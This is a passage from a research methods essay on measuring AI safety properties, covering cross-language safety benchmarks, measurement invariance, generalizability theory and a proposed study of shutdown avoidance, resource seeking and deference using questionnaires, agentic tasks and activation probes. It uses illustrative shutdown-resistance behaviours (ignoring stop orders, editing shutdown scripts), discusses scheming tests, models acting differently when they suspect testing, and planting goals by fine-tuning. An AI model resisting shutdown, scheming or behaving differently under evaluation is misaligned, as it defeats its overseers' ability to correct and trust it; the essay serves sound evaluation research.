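A third explanation is that these loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the construct varies in the sample as well as on how strongly the item reflects it. The GPT-4 runs used no characters, and 18 of the 60 items received the same answer every time, so open-mindedness may have varied less across runs than across people. If the item worked identically in both groups but the variance in open-mindedness across runs were only 12% of that across people, the loading would fall from .60 to .25. The metric step avoids this by comparing unstandardised loadings, which don't shrink when a group varies less.

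### Safety prompts in ten languages

Safety tests in several languages raise a similar question. If a model gives more harmful answers in Swahili than in English, it may be less safe in Swahili, or some prompts may work differently in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these with an item response model. They used 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and 61 configurations, made up of 16 models from five developers at up to four sampling settings each. Ten replies per prompt gave about 1.9 million responses. The probability that a reply is safe is

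1 / (1 + e^(−*a*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]))

The first bracket describes the AI model. *θ* is its general safety, and *δ* is how much that safety changes in a particular language. The second bracket describes the prompt. *β* is its difficulty in English, *γ* is the general difficulty of the language, and *τ* is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. As before, *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

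Suppose *a* is 1 and a model's safe replies to one prompt fall from 88% in English to 73% in Swahili. A *δ* of −1, a *γ* of 1 or a *τ* of 1 would each produce this drop. Other responses help distinguish them. The cause is *δ* if the model does worse on every Swahili prompt while other models don't, and *τ* if all models do worse on this prompt alone.

The calculation also needs some prompts that work the same way in every language. Without them, a researcher could raise *γ* by any amount and lower every *τ* to match, and the predictions would not change. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 *anchor items*, prompts whose behaviour seemed to differ least between English and the other languages, and kept their *τ* values close to zero.

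If all models do worse on all Swahili prompts, the data can't show, even with anchors, whether models in general are less safe in Swahili (a lower *δ* for every model) or the Swahili prompts are harder (a higher *γ*), because both give the same predictions. How much of the change is attributed to each depends on the statistical model's other assumptions.

The raw rate of unsafe replies ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across 61 configurations. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. A translation problem that affected all models equally could not produce opposite patterns in two families. A separate check found that Grok failed to understand the language in only 2.2% of cases, so such failures do not explain most of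 its safe replies.

Many prompts worked differently in translation. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17–27% for the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in *τ*, but it mattered for some extreme cases, such as a request to hot-wire a car that was translated as a request to warm one. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

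Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safety has one main dimension, because the first factor explained 7.37 times as much variance as the second. On another benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline. Finding one main dimension need not conflict with the three safety factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found across eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' prompts all test whether models avoid giving harmful help, and one language model judged every reply. Grok's unusually high rates may also have strengthened the first factor, and the 61 configurations contain only 16 different models.

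The anchors are the weakest part of the method. A standard selection procedure found no suitable prompts, so the researchers devised their own procedure and tested it on simulated data. When half the prompts had shifted in translation, with equal numbers becoming easier and harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts. When half had shifted in the same direction, 60% were, which is worse than choosing at random. The procedure can only find prompts that behave like most others, so it fails when the shifted prompts are the typical ones.

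### A shutdown goal in tests and in deployment

Researchers could apply the same steps to scenarios that look like tests and to scenarios that look like deployment. Suppose four measures of shutdown avoidance, each scored out of 100, have the loadings and averages below. The goal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the test-like scenarios.

| Measure | Loading | Test-like average | Deployment-like, goal stronger by 0.5 | The same, with one shifted baseline |
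|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a stop order | 8 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| Delaying a shutdown | 10 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Editing a shutdown script | 4 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Arguing against shutdown | 6 | 50 | 53 | 62 |
| Mean of the four | 7 | 35 | 38.5 | 40.75 |

If the measures are invariant and only the goal has changed, every average rises in proportion to its loading. In the last column, the average for arguing against shutdown rises by 12 points instead of 3, so the measure fails the scalar step. This shift in baseline distorts comparisons of averages. A researcher who used the mean of the four scores would estimate that the goal had grown by 5.75/7, or about 0.82 standard deviations, when it had grown by 0.5.

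Failure at the metric step suggests that a measure's relation to the goal has changed. Suppose the loading for arguing against shutdown falls from 6 in tests to 1 in deployment, with the goal and the intercept unchanged. The score of a model two standard deviations above average on the goal drops from 62 to 52, while the score of a model two standard deviations below average rises from 38 to 48. The average stays at 50, so comparing averages would miss the change. The correlations would reveal it, because arguing would correlate much more weakly with the other three measures.

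A failure at the configural step suggests that the measures capture a different construct, or more than one. In deployment, delaying a shutdown and editing the script might correlate with each other but not with the other two measures, perhaps because both now reflect persistence on a task. A single shutdown score would then combine two properties in deployment but measure only one in the other context.

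Unequal residual variances don't change average scores, but they affect decisions about individual models. Suppose a developer blocks any model that scores above 50 on delaying a shutdown. A model with an expected score of 40 gets blocked 2.3% of the time if its scores have a residual standard deviation of 5, and 15.9% of the time if the standard deviation is 10.

Existing data on contexts mostly concern how models rank against each other. Didenko and colleagues found that 20 language models kept much the same order on cultural values across roles and topics, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. This looks like a shifted baseline, but the loadings may also differ between contexts, since halving a loading would leave the order unchanged. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study by Trhlik and colleagues of nine models in five deployment contexts. Agreement between the rankings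 averaged .66 (1 means an identical order) and ranged from .36 to .90 across emotions and personality traits.

### Construct or method

A failed step shows that something besides the intended construct affects the scores, but not what it is. Meredith argued that biased items probably reflect another factor that differs between the groups and that the test's designers didn't intend to measure. That factor can be a method effect or a second construct. In the example, models in deployment might argue more because the system prompt includes an instruction to explain their decisions, or because they have a goal of warning users about unfinished work. Either would raise the same intercept by 9 points.

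The configural and residual steps have the same ambiguity. At the configural step, the separate factor for delaying a shutdown and editing a script could come from shared command-line software instead of persistence. For the residual step, Meredith showed that a change in how strongly a measure reflects its own specific factor can't be distinguished from a natural difference in how much the groups vary on that factor.

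Passing every step doesn't show that a difference in average scores reflects a difference in the goal, either. If models restrain themselves whenever they suspect a test, strategically or out of habit, and this lowers each score in proportion to its loading, the averages will look the same as if the goal were weaker in tests. Choosing between these explanations again requires an outside criterion or an experiment, such as removing the instruction to explain decisions.

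### How much invariance a comparison needs

Psychologists disagree about how many of the steps a measure has to pass. Wu, Li and Zumbo, whose paper focuses on comparisons between countries, call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs. Meredith thought it essential when tests are used for practical purposes such as hiring, because people with the same ability should have the same chance of selection. He was less strict about scientific research, where he thought even unequal loadings could be meaningful if they fitted a theory.

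Others accept *partial invariance*, in which some measures may differ between groups as long as enough others stay the same. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, lists several ways to find the measures that differ, including one that Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén described in 1989. In the shutdown example, a researcher would let the intercept for arguing against shutdown differ between contexts. The other three measures then all show that the goal grew by 0.5, since 4/8, 5/10 and 2/4 are all 0.5.

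This assumes that the measure that disagrees with the others is the wrong one. The same averages would result if the goal had grown by 2 standard deviations and something in deployment had lowered the baselines of the other three measures by 12, 15 and 6 points. That could happen if all three require software permissions that models have in tests but not in deployment. Like the choice of anchors, partial invariance gives the wrong answer when most of the measures have shifted, because it favours the explanation with fewer shifted measures.

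*Approximate invariance* allows many small differences instead of a few large ones. Zhang and colleagues did this by keeping the anchors' *τ* values close to zero without fixing them there. Asparouhov and Muthén's alignment method, proposed in 2014, looks for the group averages that leave most measures nearly invariant and concentrate the differences in a few. Both approaches are more realistic than requiring exact equality across ten languages, but they also rely on most measures being nearly sound.

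One can also argue that some uses don't require a measure to mean the same in every context. According to Sühr and colleagues' 2026 paper, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are valuable because they rank models reliably, often in the same order on new data. Sühr and colleagues agree that such rankings are useful, but say that this doesn't make the scores measurements of a trait. They add that the order is stable only when the models have the same training data, which is rarely true of models from different developers.

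A developer can measure how often a model ignores stop orders in deployment by counting the cases there, without assuming that the behaviour reflects a goal. The developer needs invariance when using test scores to infer how strong the goal is in deployment. Inferring average levels requires at least some measures to have equal loadings and intercepts in both contexts. Applying a fixed cut-off to individual models also requires similar residual variances.

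## How many models and contexts are needed

Invariance tests and factor models both need scores from many AI models in many contexts, and a large number of answers does not make up for having too few of either. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) analysed 60,112 scored answers from only six models, and the estimated reliability of the overall safety score had a 95% interval from zero to .879.

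### Sixty thousand answers from six models

The six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. The four benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras ran the models directly and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's calls and tools. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, processes each in a separate call, and combines the results.

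Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The effects differed greatly between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Some of the map-reduce effect comes from a change in the test, because the separate calls rarely include the multiple-choice options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Four of the five models tested regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 regained nothing.

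A smaller experiment compared answer formats, using 220 questions and five models. Asking for free answers instead of multiple-choice ones raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, and lowered them by 9.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A language model judged the free answers while a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scorer.

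The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 with multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but lost to it with free answers (60.0% to 75.0%).

### The generalizability coefficient

Shifts like these are errors for anyone who wants a ranking of models that holds in other contexts. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much of the difference between models would carry over. With every model tested in every scaffold on every benchmark, the generalizability coefficient is

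G = M / (M + MS/*s* + MB/*b* + E/(*s* × *b*))

M is the variance between models that holds across scaffolds and benchmarks. MS and MB are the variance from models responding differently to scaffolds and to benchmarks, respectively, and E is the remaining variance. The design has *s* scaffolds (counting the direct run as one) and *b* benchmarks. A benchmark's difficulty doesn't appear in the formula if it is the same for every model, because it then doesn't change the ranking.

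Gringras found G = .251. The calculation used five models because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy data. MB was the largest component, at 58.8% of the total random variance.

If MB were the only source of error, G would reach .80, a conventional threshold, with about 48 benchmarks. With four benchmarks, G = .251 implies that MB/4 is .749/.251 = 2.98 times M, so MB is about 11.9 times M. For G to reach .80, the error has to fall to a quarter of M, which takes 11.9/.25, or about 48, benchmarks.

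Adding scaffolds would help much less. The same simplified formula gives G = .50 for 12 benchmarks, and Gringras projects .51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

The figure of 48 is only an illustration, because the interval around G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. Three benchmarks would be enough if G were at the top of that range, but no number would be enough if it were at the bottom. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises G to .58, which would reduce the number needed to nine. Before Gringras excluded faulty records, G was .00.

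The interval is so wide because there are only five models, not because there are too few answers. Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, while the other four models ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. Opus therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variance between the five averages. Gringras calculated the interval by drawing five models at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. About a third of these draws leave out Opus (.8⁵ = .33), and the other four models barely differ.

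Opus was also the main model Gringras used to build the testing software. Gringras took precautions, such as automated scoring and hiding model names from the judge, but calls for an independent replication with software built by another model.

More models would make the estimate of M much more precise. If models' averages follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five models has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 25 models the interval is 0.61 to 1.9 times the estimate, and with 100 it is 0.77 to 1.35.

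### More benchmarks or more methods

Each of Gringras's benchmarks measured a different property, so MB mixes constructs with methods. A model might resist stereotypes but flatter its users, and the difference between its BBQ and sycophancy scores would be real. G counts this difference as error because it treats the benchmarks as interchangeable samples of "safety". An average over 48 benchmarks could be reliable without measuring any one property well.

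Separating the two requires several methods for each construct. In the earlier example of method variance, a goal accounts for .36 of a score's variance, the method for .36 and random error for .28. The coefficient for a single goal measured by *k* methods is then

G = .36 / (.36 + .36/*k* + .28/*k*)

Repeating a single method endlessly removes the random error but leaves G at .36/.72 = .50. Using four methods, each repeated until random error is negligible, raises G to .80. Reaching .80 without repetition takes eight methods.

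This assumes that the methods distort scores in unrelated ways. If half of the method variance came from something all the methods share, such as how obviously they are tests, the formula would count that half as goal variance. With four methods and no random error, G would be .92, but the goal would account for only 62% of the variance in the average score. A study therefore still needs methods with little in common, even if G is high.

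Likewise, G describes how well a ranking would carry over to contexts like the ones sampled. Four scaffolds chosen for convenience support conclusions about other scaffolds only if the four are reasonably typical. If a researcher tested shutdown avoidance in 30 coding tasks, a high G would not show that the ranking holds in customer service tasks.

### Which errors more data removes

Two studies from 2026 worked out which parts of a design reduce which errors. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 ratings by language-model judges. Judges differ in how they rank the same models, and this part of the error depends only on the number of judges. With a single judge, G can't exceed

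variance between models / (variance between models + model-by-judge variance)

however many questions the models answer. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was .60 for a judge drawn from a varied panel of nine and .80 for one drawn from the six most current judges (.798 before rounding). Even with the current judges, it took five to reach .80 on 30 questions.

The ceiling rose to .986 when judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, but this estimate came from different questions and only 11 systems. Pairwise judging introduced its own bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

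Adding more judges can't remove errors that all the judges share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with experts' ratings, and combining them made them match how much pupils learned less closely. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a bias from similar training data. A panel of judges could likewise agree that an agent was resisting shutdown when it was only asking for clarification.

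Repeated runs are often the least efficient use of a budget. For every budget that Anand examined, the best design used one run. With 120 calls on MT-Bench, the best design used 30 questions, each scored by four judges. Each added question or judge brings a new draw of random error, so adding them reduces random error as well as the error from the choice of questions or judges. But a study with only one run can't estimate the size of the random error, so a pilot still needs repeated runs.

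Each of those repeats has to be a newly generated response. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated ratings were at first stored copies of earlier responses, which would have made random error appear to be zero if Anand had not noticed.

Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the largest source of error depends on the task. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by language-model judges, differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and no judges, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions.

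These shares describe the error in an average score, whereas Anand's describe the error in comparisons between models. A judge who is equally strict with every model shifts the average but does not change the ranking, as long as the same judges score every model. A judge affects correlations across models only by being stricter with some models than with others.

Collecting more comparisons with the same judge and prompt can make a result more misleading. Messing compared models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but used language models as judges in place of the voters. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, an ordinary 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

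The choice of contexts also adds uncertainty to comparisons between models. The published uncertainty intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, are based only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for differences in how models react to the software that runs them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

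| Source of error when comparing AI models | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Answers vary by chance | More runs, or anything else that adds new answers |
| Models react differently to particular questions | More questions |
| Models react differently to particular contexts | More contexts |
| Judges rank the models differently | More judges |
| Methods favour different models | More methods |
| Few independent models in the sample | More independent models |

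Messing recommends running a small pilot that combines all the factors likely to matter, then projecting how much each possible addition would reduce the error. The projection covers only reliability, and Messing notes that it can't be used to check whether the questions cover the intended construct. Anand found that reliability and validity can diverge. On a set of article summaries, adding judges and articles raised reliability from .71 to .96, but agreement with experts rose only from .60 to .71.

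### How many models a correlation needs

Better measurement of each model doesn't increase the number of models. Even with error-free scores, a correlation across 25 models is imprecise. Researchers usually calculate its interval on Fisher's scale, where a correlation *r* becomes

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

and the standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. With 25 models, the 95% interval is *z* ± 1.96/√22, or ±.42. To narrow it to ±.10, a researcher would need (1.96/.10)² + 3, or about 387 models.

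| Independent models | Margin on Fisher's scale | 95% interval for a correlation of .50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±.42 | .13 to .75 |
| 99 | ±.20 | .34 to .63 |
| 387 | ±.10 | .42 to .57 |

With 25 models, a correlation of .50 between a shutdown questionnaire and an agentic task is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to strong agreement. Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare many such correlations, so applying them to a sample this small can easily lead to the wrong conclusion by chance.

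Distinguishing two constructs with a factor model takes more AI models when the constructs are more strongly correlated. In the earlier test of whether three questionnaires and three agentic tasks measure one construct or two, every loading is about .71. If the stated and enacted goals correlate at .50, about 20 models are enough to reject a single factor in 80% of studies, though the formula is only approximate for such small samples. If the goals correlate at .80, it takes about 80 models, and at .90 about 270.

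Invariance tests also differ in the sample size they need. If the differences Meredith found between women and men were the true ones, a study would need about 60 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the unequal intercepts, and about 250 to have the same chance of detecting the unequal residual variances.

These calculations assume that the program finds a proper solution. Marsh and Bailey's simulations showed that it rarely does for the full model when both the sample and the matrix are small, so adding constructs or methods helps, as does adding AI models.

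A large sample does not correct a bifactor model that has the wrong structure. Strauss and Preacher found inflated loadings on the general factor even with 7,500 simulated people. When a bifactor model and a correlated-factors model imply identical correlations, as in the earlier example with nine measures, testing more AI models cannot distinguish the two structures.

A single minimum for all these analyses is therefore not very useful. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) cites a requirement of more than 100 cases for a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks. That analysis found one factor with loadings above .76, which is relatively easy to estimate. A hundred models might be far too few to separate two goals that correlate at .90, especially if many of them come from the same developers.

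### Models from the same family

These numbers refer to independent models. Models from one family often share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so a second model from the same family adds less information than one from a different family. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected each model's responses. The rankings for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o-mini correlated at .44, while correlations between models from different families were close to zero.

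A researcher can estimate how many independent models a sample is worth. Suppose that a study has *n* models in families of *m*. For each measure, the researcher estimates the share of the variance between models that lies between families, here *q* for the questionnaire and *t* for the task. If the two measures are really uncorrelated, the effective number of models for their correlation is roughly

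*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *q* × *t*)

With 100 models in ten families of ten and both shares at .50, the effective number is 100/3.25, or about 31. The margin on Fisher's scale grows from ±.20 to ±.37. If the members of each family were identical on both measures, the effective number would be ten, the number of families.

The shares have to come from the measures under study. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that one family of checkpoints had a correlation of .90 on a pooled score but .556 on a composite of its own. Using .90 for the composite would greatly overstate the dependence.

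An effective number of models can also mix agreement on correct answers with shared error. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages. The number of positive votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would have if the models had voted independently, so the five models counted as 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent evaluations. But accurate models agree because they are right, so if all five had classified every package correctly, the same formula would have counted them as one.

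Researchers can check whether a result depends on a particular family by repeating the analysis without it. Contreras dropped each of the 17 developers in turn, refitted the five factors, and measured how closely the new loadings matched the originals. This check would reveal a factor that comes from one developer's models, but not one that comes from differences between developers in general, because the remaining 16 still differ from each other.

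*CogBattery* (2026) goes further with 54 models from 23 families. It analyses individual models and family averages separately, and calculates uncertainty by resampling whole families. It also predicts each family's scores from a model fitted to the others, which is a harder test than checking that the loadings stay similar. It counts failed and impossible solutions instead of replacing them, which shows how often the data were too weak for the model.

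A multilevel model estimates between-family and within-family relationships at the same time, but it needs several AI models per family to do this well. Contreras's 25 models from 17 developers leave only 25 − 17 = 8 independent comparisons within developers, while the 54 models in *CogBattery* leave 31.

A multilevel model of this kind usually treats all members of a family as equally related, although two versions of one small AI model may be much closer to each other than to the developer's largest model. Linguists face the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that a separate baseline for each language family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the structure inside families. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, argue that picking one language per family discards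 most of the data and still doesn't make the languages independent. They recommend methods that keep every language and account for its place in the family tree.

*PhyloLM* (2024) estimates how closely AI models are related from the text they produce, without information about their training, and recovers known families and subfamilies. A researcher could start from these estimates when deciding how much statistical dependence to assume between each pair of models. However, similar text may be a poor guide to similar goals, and a family tree can't easily represent a model trained on the outputs of several others.

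Regularisation can make a small study's estimates more stable by pulling them towards a value chosen in advance, such as zero. Suppose a researcher expects correlations near zero, with a standard deviation of .20 on Fisher's scale, and observes .50. The combined estimate is about .25 with 25 models, because more than half of the weight goes to the prior expectation, and .47 with 387 models. Regularisation can prevent impossible solutions and extreme estimates, but it can't provide the information that more models would. *CogBattery* uses a penalty of only 10⁻⁶ in its predictions, which keeps the calculation stable and otherwise has little effect on the estimates.

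### Adding checkpoints, variants or personas

There are far fewer than 387 independent developers of language models. Researchers can add cases by using *checkpoints* (versions saved during training), fine-tuned variants or personas, but each changes the population the results describe.

| Cases added | Population studied | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Models from other developers | Released models | There are few, and they share training data |
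| Checkpoints of one training run | Stages of that run | Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, and many scores change together |
| Fine-tuned variants of one model | Effects of particular kinds of training | The training may create unusually large differences |
| Personas of one model | Characters the model can play | Scores may reflect only the description of the character |

Scores for shutdown avoidance might rise across checkpoints on both a questionnaire and an agentic task only because the model becomes better at understanding both. Removing the trend over training would help, but it could also remove a real change in the goal.

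Fine-tuned variants are more useful for testing a measure, because the researcher decides how they differ. If one set of variants learns to avoid shutdown and another doesn't, a good measure should score the two sets differently. But correlations between measures across these variants don't carry over to released models. Suppose a goal accounts for .36 of the variance in each of two scores and unrelated influences account for the other .64, so the scores correlate at .36. If fine-tuning quadruples the goal's variance and leaves everything else unchanged, the correlation rises to 1.44/(1.44 + .64), or .69, even though the measures are no better.

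With personas, as in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the correlations describe differences between one model's characters, not between models.

Counting variants as separate models can also make a test seem better at distinguishing models than it is. Anand treated 14 models under three prompts each as 42 systems. On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the variance between these systems came from giving the same model different prompts. When Anand counted each model only once, the single-judge ceiling for the nine-judge panel fell from .60 to .40.

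## Designing a study of goal measures

None of the studies described so far measured several goals in the same AI models by self-report, behaviour and activations. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) finds a similar gap in work on AI preferences, where five published studies use four families of instrument but nobody has checked one family against another on the same outcomes and models. A study that filled this gap for goals would need to measure at least three goals by at least three methods each, which gives a minimum of nine combinations of goal and method.

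### The nine cells

The study could measure the goals of avoiding shutdown, gaining resources and deferring to the user. Shutdown avoidance and resource seeking may well be correlated. Deference should be largely independent of both, and Campbell and Fiske recommended including such a construct.

| Goal | Balanced self-report | Choices in agentic tasks | Activation probe: the two roles that define it |
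|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown | Statements for and against resisting shutdown | Delaying its own shutdown, minus delaying the restart of an unrelated program | An assistant that resists shutdown, and one that accepts it |
| Gaining resources | Statements for and against acquiring spare access | Taking permissions the task doesn't need, minus taking equally useless items that give no access | An assistant that collects access, and one that uses the minimum |
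| Deferring to the user | Statements for and against giving way to a mistaken user | Following a user's faulty plan, minus choosing the same plan when nobody has suggested it | An assistant that gives way, and one that holds its position |

Each cell has three indicators, one each from software development, office work and scientific research, so every AI model gets 27 scores. Using the same three settings in every cell keeps the subject matter the same across methods. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and synthetic items for 28 propensities, some of which could be adapted for this study.

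The self-report score is half the difference between a model's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages, which cancels answer bias. On a five-point scale, it runs from −2 to +2.

The task score is the difference between two rates. If an agent delays its own shutdown in 60% of runs and the restart of an unrelated program in 45%, its score is 15 points. The subtraction removes a general tendency to postpone interruptions, but it makes the score noisier. The standard error is about 10 points with 50 runs of each version, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 500 runs of each.

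To build a probe, the researcher has a model play each of the two roles and averages its activations at one layer. The difference between the averages is the probe's direction. The researcher then measures how far along this direction the model's activations lie when it plays no role. These raw values can't be compared between models, because each network has its own activation space and scale. One solution is to locate the ordinary activations between the two roles:

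probe score = (ordinary − low role) / (high role − low role)

A model that measures 2 in the low role, 10 in the high role and 4 ordinarily scores .25, because 4 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 10. This scoring assumes that all models play the roles to the same extreme. If the same model reached only 6 in the high role, its score would double to .50.

Outside researchers can read activations only in models with published weights, which further reduces the number of independent models available.

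### Errors in behavioural scores

A model's score on an agentic task can reflect its ability as well as its goals. Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, concluded in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that its scheming tests mix ability and propensity in a way that is hard to disentangle. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because the whole difference could come from propensity. Apollo Research considers only one of its conditions a clean measure of propensity, a test of deliberate underperformance in which the prompt gives the model no goal.

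The tasks in the new study should likewise never tell the agent to value survival or resources. They also need a version in which the user asks the agent to delay the shutdown. If a model can't delay the shutdown when asked, its failure to do so unasked is not evidence about its goals.

A scorer can also produce scores that are too low or too high. If it counts only secret sabotage, an agent that openly objects to its replacement in every run scores zero, the same as an agent that doesn't react. If it checks an output file before the agent has written to it and treats the empty file as a violation, even a compliant agent gets a high score. Collecting more runs would repeat both errors. Researchers should read a sample of transcripts before the main study and record open objections, covert actions and no reaction as separate outcomes.

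Even a correctly recorded action may not reflect the model's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through small grid mazes to a goal square. When a maze contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A resource task that counted every unnecessary pickup would score this as resource seeking, so the design subtracts the rate at which the model picks up useless items.

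### What internal measures can contribute

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the agent's picture of the maze from its activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the agent may have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken map. A similar probe in a shutdown task could show whether an agent that ignored a shutdown notice had registered it.

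The 57.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a random move will often be right on a reconstructed map. The real maze also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did (about 87% against 82.5%).

Arghal and colleagues also doubt whether the agent uses the information the probes found. They replaced some of its activations with activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The agent's actions changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the maze description or just before the action. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions the probes read had no effect. The prompt also supplied the goal, so the probes decoded beliefs and plans, not a goal the model had before the task.

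In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes directly with self-reports. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In 100 conversations per model, they read each probe during the model's reply and then asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. They did not keep the question and its answer in the conversation.

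The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. A probe reading one standard deviation higher at that point went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on which state was measured. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe after the question, just as the model began its answer, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. The question had moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

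Ratings of different states correlated with each other at .23 on average, which was stronger than a rating's association with the earlier probe reading for the same state. By Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, this suggests method variance in the ratings. Even when the probes were read after the question, a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

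The error may also lie in the probes. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses instead of an internal state, and that a reading taken after the question may reflect the rating the model is about to give. They found that pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models seem to use this information. All these associations are within models, so they don't show whether probes would rank different models correctly.

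### Keeping the methods separate

These results suggest running the questionnaire, the tasks and the probe readings in separate conversations to keep the three methods distinct, because a question can change both the behaviour and the activations that follow it.

The researcher should also take probe readings before the model has reasoned. In the maze study, a probe predicted the agent's next move 66.5% of the time after the agent had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before and 25% by chance. A reading taken after reasoning partly reflects the action the model is about to take, so it would be expected to agree with the task score.

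The examples that define a probe should not come from questionnaire answers, because the probe would then be a second way of scoring the questionnaire. Examples for the two roles should mention shutdown equally often, or the probe may detect only the topic. A program or human raters should score the tasks, because a language-model judge may share the tested models' standard for how a good assistant sounds.

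Even with these precautions, all three methods use the same network, and it may recognise each of them as a test.

### Calibration with planted goals

Researchers can train a model to have a known goal and see which measures detect it. From each of several base models, they would make one variant for each of the three goals and a control variant with the same amount of neutral training. By the score equation, apart from random error,

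change in score = (loading × change in construct) + (loading × change in method factor)

If the training changes only the goal, the second term is zero, and any change in the score comes from the goal. A correlation across released models can't establish that differences in score come from the goal, because the models also differ in size, developer and training. Scores on a good shutdown measure should rise in the shutdown variant and stay the same in the resource and control variants.

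The researcher could also plant a goal in two ways to help separate stated goals from enacted ones. Some variants could be trained on demonstrations of the behaviour and others on documents that describe the model as having the goal. If demonstrations mainly changed the task scores and documents mainly changed the self-reports, that would be better evidence for two constructs than any correlation in the matrix.

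The researcher first has to confirm that the training worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each trained model to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model. Only 7 of 13 models passed. In the goal study, this check should use different situations from the agentic tasks, because otherwise the tasks would be guaranteed to seem valid.

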